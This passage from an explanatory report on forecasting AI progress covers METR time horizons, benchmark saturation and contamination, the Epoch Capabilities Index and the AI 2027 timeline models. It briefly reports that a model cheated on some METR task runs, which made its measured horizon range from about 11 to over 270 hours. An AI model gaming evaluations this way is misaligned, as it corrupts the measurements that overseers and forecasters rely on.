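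A deeper problem is that a doubling may not mean the same thing at every length. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two Berkeley statisticians, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without this assumption. It found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did.

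This result affects how to interpret the fastest doubling times. METR estimated that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on the new suite, which is inside the flat stretch. A fit that starts in 2024 therefore includes a period in which small improvements could produce large gains in the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon grew exponentially, but part of the apparent acceleration may come from the scale itself. Any such effect would have ended once the leading models passed a horizon of 30 minutes, so it can't explain the rise from one hour to 12 hours between early 2025 and early 2026.

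Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted in November 2026, allowed for uncertainty in each task's length and for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

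This makes the growth rate a more reliable input to a forecast than any single horizon, provided that the forecast states which period it covers. But projections also need a starting point and a target, which are single horizons and so have the larger errors.

### Why the measure reached its ceiling

A fitted curve is most reliable when there are many tasks on both sides of the point where it crosses 50%. By early 2026 the leading models were succeeding at most of METR's tasks, and too few harder ones remained for a reliable fit. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. One more success among those five raises the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

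METR also estimated the length of many of the long tasks instead of measuring it. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, it had timed people on five. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks lacked valid human timings. Estimates were therefore most common among tasks about as long as the newest models' horizons.

Opus 4.6's interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans more than three and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress even at a doubling time of four months. It overlaps almost entirely with the interval for Mythos Preview, so researchers can't tell from this measure which model is more capable. Cotra wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite "nearly saturated", and in May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were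 unreliable.

Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. The lowest and highest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is about a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months. A few disputed runs would change the estimate far less if the suite had plenty of hard tasks that the model could not cheat on.

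Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task, so a single 16-hour task needs roughly 64 hours of skilled work. Some of that work yields no usable time because the attempt fails. In the 2025 study, 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, 2026, assesses publicly available models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old suite, and it finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Forecasters who need a current figure should start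 from this update but shouldn't simply join its values to the older series, because the January revision showed how much new tasks can change the measured horizon of the same model.

### Objections and METR's replies

METR times skilled people who are new to each project, whereas most professionals know their own code well. To measure the difference, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of METR's own software issues. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. The AI models' success matched what the contractors' times would predict rather than what the staff's times would.

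METR accepts the point and says that a two-hour task is best understood as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Dividing Opus 4.5's 320 minutes by 5 to 18 gives about 18 to 64 minutes of work for someone who knows the project. The conversion is rough because the comparison covered few tasks. If the same factor applied at every task length, the doubling time would stay the same, but models would reach any given horizon about 9 to 17 months later, assuming that horizons double every four months. The doubling time would change if knowing the project helped more on long tasks than on short ones.

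Critics also object to the 50% success rate, since few employers would accept work that failed half the time. METR replies that the trend is similar at a higher success rate. In the 2025 study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. A stricter standard would therefore make the forecast dates later but barely change the growth rate.

This reply is convincing for an 80% success rate but not for the higher reliability that many jobs require. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but has not measured them. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The curve can't reliably replace those measurements. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, it would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that figure depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed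 shape.

The narrow range of tasks is a more serious limitation for forecasts of AI surpassing people across many domains. METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but with horizons of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A 100-fold difference is about 6.6 doublings, or more than two years at four months per doubling. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The horizon is more relevant to forecasts of an Automated Coder, whose work resembles the tasks in the suite, than to forecasts of AI that matches experts at virtually everything.

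Even within software, automatic scoring favours tasks with a clear right answer. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this leaves out the messiness of real jobs, and he cites much shorter horizons on AI companies' own tasks. Kwa and colleagues at METR had already checked for this problem by scoring their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change during the task or resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves.

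That finding supports the trend only for a narrow range of tasks, because even the messier ones were scored automatically. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when reviewers judged the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. The November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America links the gap to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This works well in coding and maths because a program can check the answers, but it is harder to use for decisions such as which research direction to pursue, where success may take a long time to confirm.

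## Measuring progress by benchmark scores and combined indexes

The time horizon compares AI with people by how long a task takes people. Most benchmarks give only the percentage of tasks solved, but a forecaster can easily turn that into a claim anyone can check on a leaderboard, such as that a publicly available model will score at least 90% on a named test by the end of 2027.

Reaching the threshold doesn't show that AI surpasses people in the field, because most benchmarks are meant for comparing AI models with each other. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, adopts a definition of a benchmark as a shared framework that researchers choose for this purpose. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add that benchmark designers often base the difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what people can do, and prefer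 tasks that are easy to grade.

Passing an exam is also weaker evidence of other abilities for an AI than for a person. Someone who passes a hard mathematics exam can usually read a long email thread and notice that a file is missing, so examiners needn't test for that. An AI that passes the same exam may not be able to do this. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every problem in one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks, but it met only about two-thirds of the requirements when Hong and colleagues gave it routine work from their own office.

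### How long hard benchmarks lasted

The four benchmarks below were all very hard for AI when they came out.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at release | Best score in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | Under 10% (January 2025) | 65%, with tools |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles with a hidden rule | Single digits (March 2025) | 95% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, on a corrected set |
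| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | About 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% |

The September scores on the first two come from Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, which compared the two leading models of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam (65% against 57.2%), and Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 (95% against 90%). Humanity's Last Exam was therefore the only one of the four benchmarks on which the best models still fell clearly short of a perfect score after more than a year and a half.

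Epoch AI, a research organization that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A benchmark can therefore easily saturate before the end date of a short-horizon forecast that uses it. If a forecaster in 2025 had chosen a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of AGI by 2030, AI systems would have reached that score within 18 months, and this would have shown very little about whether AGI had arrived.

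The early and late scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 come from different sets of problems. The early score of about 5% represents two or three of the original 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 in this tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98%, and the newsletter Latent Space gives 97.6%, or about one miss in 43. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra later solved the last problem, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections can't plausibly explain a rise from three problems to all of them, but they do affect the date of saturation, because no model can get close to 100% while the answer key contains mistakes.

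A model's benchmark score can depend on the test harness, the software that connects the model to the test and determines what it sees at each step and how much of its earlier work it keeps. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% on its standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. A forecast of "80% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would have been right or wrong depending on the harness, which few forecasters would have thought to specify.

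The software company MindStudio notes that the higher score arguably reflects how customers use the model, but that OpenAI's launch chart compared it with scores from older models tested under less favourable conditions. The standard harness is better for measuring a trend. The best score on it rose from about 30% in July 2026 to 62.7% in September. The foundation's Greg Kamradt said that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation also cautioned that saturating the benchmark does not prove general intelligence.

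Scores on a fixed test usually follow an S-curve, staying near zero, rising quickly and then flattening. *AI #195* (November 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that the easy and hard questions in most benchmarks are closer in difficulty than the designers think, so a model that starts to solve some soon solves most. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the early scores will therefore predict saturation much too late. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5% to over 60% in six months partly reflects how close its tasks are in difficulty.

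By November 2026 companies were reporting scores on newer tests, but the scores were no easier to compare. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, it reported a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* notes that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine Fable tasks in which a fallback model was used. Including those nine tasks could raise Fable's average by at most about seven points, which is more than the reported lead.

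### Faulty tasks, leaked answers and training for the test

SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs that Kwa and colleagues used to check their trend, shows how faulty tasks can distort a measure of progress. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed to solve. Epoch's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audited problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems had such tests.

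A model that fixed every bug correctly could therefore expect to score only about 84%. As models approached that ceiling, their scores would level off even if their programming kept improving, and a forecaster could mistake this for a plateau in AI. A score well above the ceiling would be suspicious, because the easiest way for a model to pass a faulty test is to have been trained on the official solution. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

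Contamination occurs when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. It raises scores without a matching gain in ability, and it tends to get worse over time as people discuss and copy a published test. Scores on an old public benchmark can therefore rise faster than ability, even if every question is sound.

Companies can also train models for a test without seeing its questions, by using similar ones. Hong and colleagues compare this to a school that teaches its pupils to pass the SAT. The training produces a real but narrow skill. Benchmarks may also contain shortcuts. Mowshowitz describes one in Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which is meant to measure judgement in AI safety research. With the shortcut removed, newer models score lower than older ones, and some score below chance. He suggests this may partly reflect a difference in research philosophy, since the answers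 are matters of opinion. Either way, a forecaster who extrapolated the original scores would have been measuring the wrong thing.

Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month, tests that a program generates when they are given, and hidden question sets with strict limits on access. They also want organizations outside the leading AI companies to maintain these tests. Each remedy has a drawback for forecasting. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, which would break the trend in scores. Generated tests suit only tasks that a program can write and grade. Hidden questions are harder to leak, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes like those in FrontierMath.

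### Combining benchmarks into one scale

A combined index addresses saturation by linking old tests to new ones. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which adapts a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The paper applies it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

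Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and the expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a* × (*C* − *D*))).

This is almost the same curve that METR uses, with the difficulty of a whole benchmark in place of the length of a task. On this curve, the expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. The method does not assume any particular relationship between difficulty and human working time. It also does not use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves.

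An example shows how the scores determine the rest. It uses two benchmarks from Epoch AI's *Methodology*: WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming on unusual problems, and ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmark that preceded ARC-AGI-2. Suppose two models get these results.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 39% | 25% |
| Model B | 59% | 72% |

The first step is to convert each score into its log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which equal *a* × (*C* − *D*) under the formula. On WeirdML, the log-odds are −0.45 for A and 0.36 for B, a difference of 0.81. On ARC-AGI, they are −1.10 and 0.94, a difference of 2.04. Both differences reflect the same gap in capability, so ARC-AGI's slope must be about 2.5 times as steep as WeirdML's.

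The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty would change no prediction, nor would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The scale therefore requires two chosen reference points, here 140 for A and 150 for B. WeirdML's slope is then 0.81 ÷ 10, or about 0.08, and ARC-AGI's is about 0.20. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which the log odds are zero, about 145 for both benchmarks.

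A third model that took only WeirdML and scored 80% would get a capability of about 163, and its expected score on ARC-AGI would be 97%. The index can therefore compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models took overlapping sets of tests. Saturated benchmarks give poor estimates of capability. If a model took only ARC-AGI, scoring 99% instead of 98% would raise its estimated capability by more than three points, and a single faulty question could cause that difference.

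No set of values fits every score exactly in real data, so the researchers look for the best overall fit. Ho and colleagues used least squares. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch now includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so it can keep extending the scale only if someone keeps building harder tests.

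The choice of benchmarks affects the combined score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight without changing any questions. They also think their mix leans towards mathematics and reasoning. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from the 11 fields in which they expect AI to matter most, including chip design and law. They deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering, so giving programming more weight could have changed the order. Anthropic builds its own version of the ECI mostly from internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to an online note titled *Epoch AI*.

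### How fast the index has risen

The table shows some of the models that set a new record when they came out, with 90% intervals where available.

| Model | Release | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Reference point |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Reference point |
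| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | |

The last figure comes from Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026), and the others come from data that Epoch AI collected on September 1. Epoch fitted a straight line to the record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026 and found a rise of 14 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra works out to about 15 points a year, or 16 if Astra's score is 167, as another Epoch page lists it.

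The line also predicted a score of 165.3 for the start of September 2026, close to the 166 scored by Astra, which was released two days after Epoch published the analysis. This was an easy test, because the 90% interval ran from 162 to almost 171 and the last model used in the fit was only three months old.

Epoch AI estimated that progress was about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, but cautioned that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The faster growth roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In its September analysis, Epoch compared kinds of model rather than periods, and estimated growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The trend line for the other models runs until February 2025, overlapping with the line for reasoning models by several months.

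The evidence for acceleration is good but not conclusive. Ho and colleagues found that the growth rate had increased by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. When they ran their detection method on simulated data without any acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found acceleration in three.

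The exception was an index based on the second version of WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests as one explanation that recent training has not focused on this setting, though it also had only about a year of earlier data, which would make any change hard to detect. If the explanation is right, part of the acceleration is specific to the kinds of task that companies train for. The ECI and METR's time horizon both rely heavily on such tasks, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems. Progress on other tasks matters at least as much for forecasting when AI will surpass people in most fields.

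Revisions to the index can also affect forecasts. In one undated copy of *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, traders gave a 62% chance to a score of 170 or more. Epoch's September line reaches 169.9 on December 31, so a small revision could decide the outcome. Under the market's rules, the resolver uses Epoch's latest official scores but may adjust them, or declare the question ambiguous, if their meaning changes.

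Publishers do revise their indexes. The website Globaia, which credits Epoch's data, puts GPT-4 at 122 and the best current model at 174. Epoch's September data had GPT-4 at 126, so the two sets of scores probably come from different editions, and 174 shouldn't be compared directly with the September scores. Artificial Analysis, which publishes a rival index, moved to a fifth version in October 2026, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192*. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, but forecasters shouldn't put these scores on the same trend line as scores from before the change.

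### Why no value means human level

Epoch fixes the ECI's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. No value on the scale represents a person. A model that scores 166 tends to do better across these benchmarks than one that scores 150, but the scores don't show that it is 11% more capable or how it compares with a human professional. A forecaster who says that AI will surpass people when the index reaches some number has to justify that number separately.

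One way to place people on the index would be to give them the same tests and read their position off the curve, but the result would depend on the test. Suppose skilled people scored 90% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Epoch gives the two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. The formula would then place people at about 173 using WeirdML and 156 using ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that difference moves the date by more than a year.

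A single number also describes people badly. An expert in one field may know almost nothing about another, so mathematicians and historians would get very different scores depending on which tests they took. AI models are more even, but they also have strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that involves images. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks and 164 on one for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in software engineering. AI could therefore pass the best people in one field well before another, and the overall score wouldn't show when either happened.

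Forecasters can also convert the index into a time horizon. On models that METR had also measured, Ho and colleagues found that capability explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, close to METR's own estimate. The conversion relates the index to how long tasks take people, but the result has the weaknesses of any time horizon, and the forecaster still has to decide how long a horizon counts as surpassing people.

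Forecasters can also compare index scores with performance on actual jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on Epoch's own work in November 2026. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, so if any ECI value corresponds to that standard, it was above the best score at the time.

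## Turning a trend into a date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs a starting value, a growth rate and a target. Suppose the target is a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so the target is 167 times longer, or 7.4 doublings away. The table shows when the horizon would reach one working year and three working years at different doubling times. The shortest doubling time is METR's fit to models released since 2024, and the longest is its fit to models released since 2019. Kokotajlo used the four-month doubling time in April 2026.

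| Doubling time | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | April 2028 |
| Four months | July 2028 | January 2029 |
| 196 days | January 2030 | November 2030 |

Tripling the target adds 1.6 doublings, which take about five to ten months. The choice of growth rate moves the date by more than two years.

The starting value is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach one year in December 2028 from the low end and in September 2027 from the high end. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay the date. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 was almost eleven times as long as its 80% horizon, and the same ratio for Opus 4.6 would add 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months.

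The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. By this rule, as of early 2026, the trend since 2019 might hold until about 2033, but the faster trend since 2024 only until about early 2028. The faster trend would reach one working year just before then and three working years slightly after.

### Choosing the target

Forecasters have to judge what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. METR can measure the horizons of existing models, but none of them has replaced a company's programmers yet, so nobody can measure the horizon required. Forecasters who work closely together have chosen very different targets.

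*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement that explains the dates in *AI 2027*, estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is a higher bar than an Automated Coder. An AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Jurkovic thought this would require an 80% horizon of about 1.5 working months, while Lifland thought it would require one of 10 working years. The two targets are 6.3 doublings apart, or more than two years at four months per doubling.

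Lifland's figure was as high as ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and their human times come from less specialized people. For a company's actual work, timed against the best engineers, he thought six months would be enough. His 80% interval around the ten-year figure ran from one month to 1,200 years, almost 14 doublings.

The disagreement continued after the group switched to the Automated Coder. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, a reader noted that Lifland's target was now 125 years and Kokotajlo's was three years. Another reader, a physicist, suggested that one month at 80% reliability might already be enough. One month and 125 years are more than ten doublings apart, so on a steady exponential trend the choice of target could move the date by three and a half years.

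### The two methods behind *AI 2027*

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods, "time-horizon extension" and "benchmarks and gaps". Both run a simulation many times, drawing each input at random from a range and calculating a date in each run, to produce a distribution of dates.

Time-horizon extension continues METR's trend until it reaches the target. The inputs, with 80% intervals in brackets, were as follows.

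| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Current 80% horizon (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 15 minutes |
| Target horizon, Lifland | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) |
| Target horizon, Jurkovic | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

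Jurkovic's target is about ten doublings away and Lifland's is about 16, which would take 45 and 73 months at a constant doubling time. Adding four months for speed and cost and subtracting 1.2 months for the internal lead gives early 2029 for Jurkovic and mid-2031 for Lifland. The published medians were both 2027. Most of the difference comes from two further assumptions, that doublings may get shorter over time and that AI will speed up AI research before a superhuman coder exists.

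The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks and defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they expected the best human to score in eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6, and the median human scored 0.66 after eight hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve with an assumed ceiling of about 2.0 to past scores, and the curve reached 1.5 during 2026.

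An AI that saturates RE-Bench still couldn't do an engineer's job. The forecasters listed the gaps that would remain and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a company of professional forecasters that co-wrote the supplement, made its own estimates. These are the median estimates, in months.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
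|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

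The sums are only a rough guide, because adding medians doesn't generally give the median of the total. The simulation also shortens the gaps, on the assumption that AI speeds up research along the way.

Data on time horizons helped to set the first row, but most of the others came from intuition. For the gap with vague instructions, Lifland guessed how many months of progress AI would need to do without repeated attempts and feedback on RE-Bench. He multiplied this by a guess about how much harder real tasks are, then reduced the result by a guess about how much the earlier progress would already have helped. He asked an OpenAI model to combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and judged this roughly right.

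### How FutureSearch got 2032

FutureSearch used the benchmarks-and-gaps method and roughly agreed with Lifland and Jurkovic about when AI would saturate RE-Bench, but its median forecast for a superhuman coder was January 2032, years later than theirs.

FutureSearch's estimate for long tasks was the lowest of the three, so its later date comes entirely from the other gaps, which add up to about 62 months for FutureSearch and 25 for Lifland. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch said the largest disagreement concerned work without quick feedback. If a software task takes a person six months, he found it hard to see how a company could create the training data or check the AI's answers much faster than that. FutureSearch also doubted that skill at small code changes would carry over to changes of 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000. It expected the price of running AI to fall about tenfold a year,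 while the other forecasters had started from about fiftyfold.

"Anything else" accounts for ten months of the disagreement. Schwarz's main candidate was communication, since engineers have to divide up a project, choose an approach and combine the results. Nobody had good data on most of these gaps, so FutureSearch's estimates are no better supported than Lifland's. But comparing the two shows how far the date can move when competent forecasters use the same method with different inputs.

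The table gives the published medians for a superhuman coder, with 80% intervals.

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | Not used |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| After adjustments for outside factors | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

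The dates in the *AI 2027* story reflect Kokotajlo's earlier median rather than these calculations. Lifland said on AXRP that the group finished the timelines forecast late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. He described the forecast mainly as an explanation of the group's reasoning.

### Superexponential growth

Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the last. Lifland gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%, and in those simulations each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 4.5 months, the next doublings take 4.05, 3.65 and 3.28 months, and the tenth takes only 1.74. The total time for *n* doublings, in months, is

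4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. This trend completes infinitely many doublings in the time a steady trend takes to complete ten. If it starts in March 2025, it would reach every horizon, however long, by December 2028.

| Growth | Time to 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Time to 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 45 months | 73 months |
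| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

Shrinking doubling times bring the dates forward and make the choice of target matter much less. The two targets are 28 months apart if the doubling time is constant, but less than eight months apart if it shrinks. A forecaster who assumes superexponential growth can therefore set an extremely demanding target and still get an early date.

Lifland and Jurkovic had two main arguments for this kind of growth. The first was that the doubling time METR measured had been about 3.5 months since 2024, compared with seven months over the whole period, although the recent figure came from few models. They also thought that people need fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. They weren't sure that this applied to AI, which had relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

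The AI Futures Project later added a theoretical argument that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon has no upper limit, so the trend must reach infinity at some point. Kokotajlo illustrated this with a simple model of how performance improves with time spent on a task. AI starts ahead, but people improve faster and eventually overtake it, and the point at which they do is AI's time horizon. Once AI improves at least as fast as people over the course of a task, they never overtake it and its horizon is infinite.

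The physicist in the discussion objected that a software engineer might spend ten years of a career writing software, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already exceed what any one person could do, and its horizon could keep growing exponentially afterwards. Chess programs passed the best players long ago and are still improving at a finite rate. Kokotajlo agreed that an ordinary exponential trend with a lower target was a reasonable alternative, and the group's later model allows for it. The theoretical argument gives no reason to expect each doubling to take less time before AI can replace programmers, though it may be right about the distant future.

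The recent data don't settle the question either. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought the faster trend was probably not superexponential growth, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up as well, including ones for which the theory predicts no such effect. He thought it more likely that companies had rapidly increased their use of reinforcement learning since 2024 and would soon be unable to keep increasing it so quickly. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's difficulty scale may also explain part of the acceleration.

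### A check of the equations

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the timelines forecast's text and code. It objected slightly to the exponential curve and much more strongly to the superexponential one. The supplement gave little reason for choosing 10%, and the original simulations included no uncertainty in that figure. The starting horizon also had surprisingly little influence. If today's AI had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the formula above would delay Lifland's 10-year target by only about eight months. When someone ran the whole simulation with this starting value, the most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland replied that the inputs depend on each other, and that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also give superexponential growth a lower probability.

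The critique also fitted two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The curves matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other only a few months. With so few points, a good fit to the past does little to show which curve to trust.

Another objection concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. The simulation assumed a small speed-up in 2025 that would grow exponentially until the superhuman coder arrived. It applied this to every scenario, so even the "exponential" one grew faster than an exponential. Running the equation back to 2022 implied that research had become about two-thirds faster by 2025. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

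The benchmarks-and-gaps simulation used a range for the date of saturation that each forecaster had chosen by judgment, and never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The critique also found that a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* forecast was not an output of the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic a $500 bounty. They accepted that the graph misrepresented a typical run and that the text should have explained the adjusted RE-Bench dates and the extra growth in the "exponential" scenario. They dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth and agreed that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary.

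They disagreed that a forecast should leave out factors for which no data exist. They thought every forecast of this kind needs intuitive estimates, and that theirs was still the least bad model available. They also defended the ceiling they assumed for RE-Bench. A curve fitted without a preset ceiling levels off at about 0.5, but the benchmark's reference solutions score 1.0, so higher scores are clearly possible. This defence is sound, but it means that human judgment, not the scores, determined where the curve would level off.

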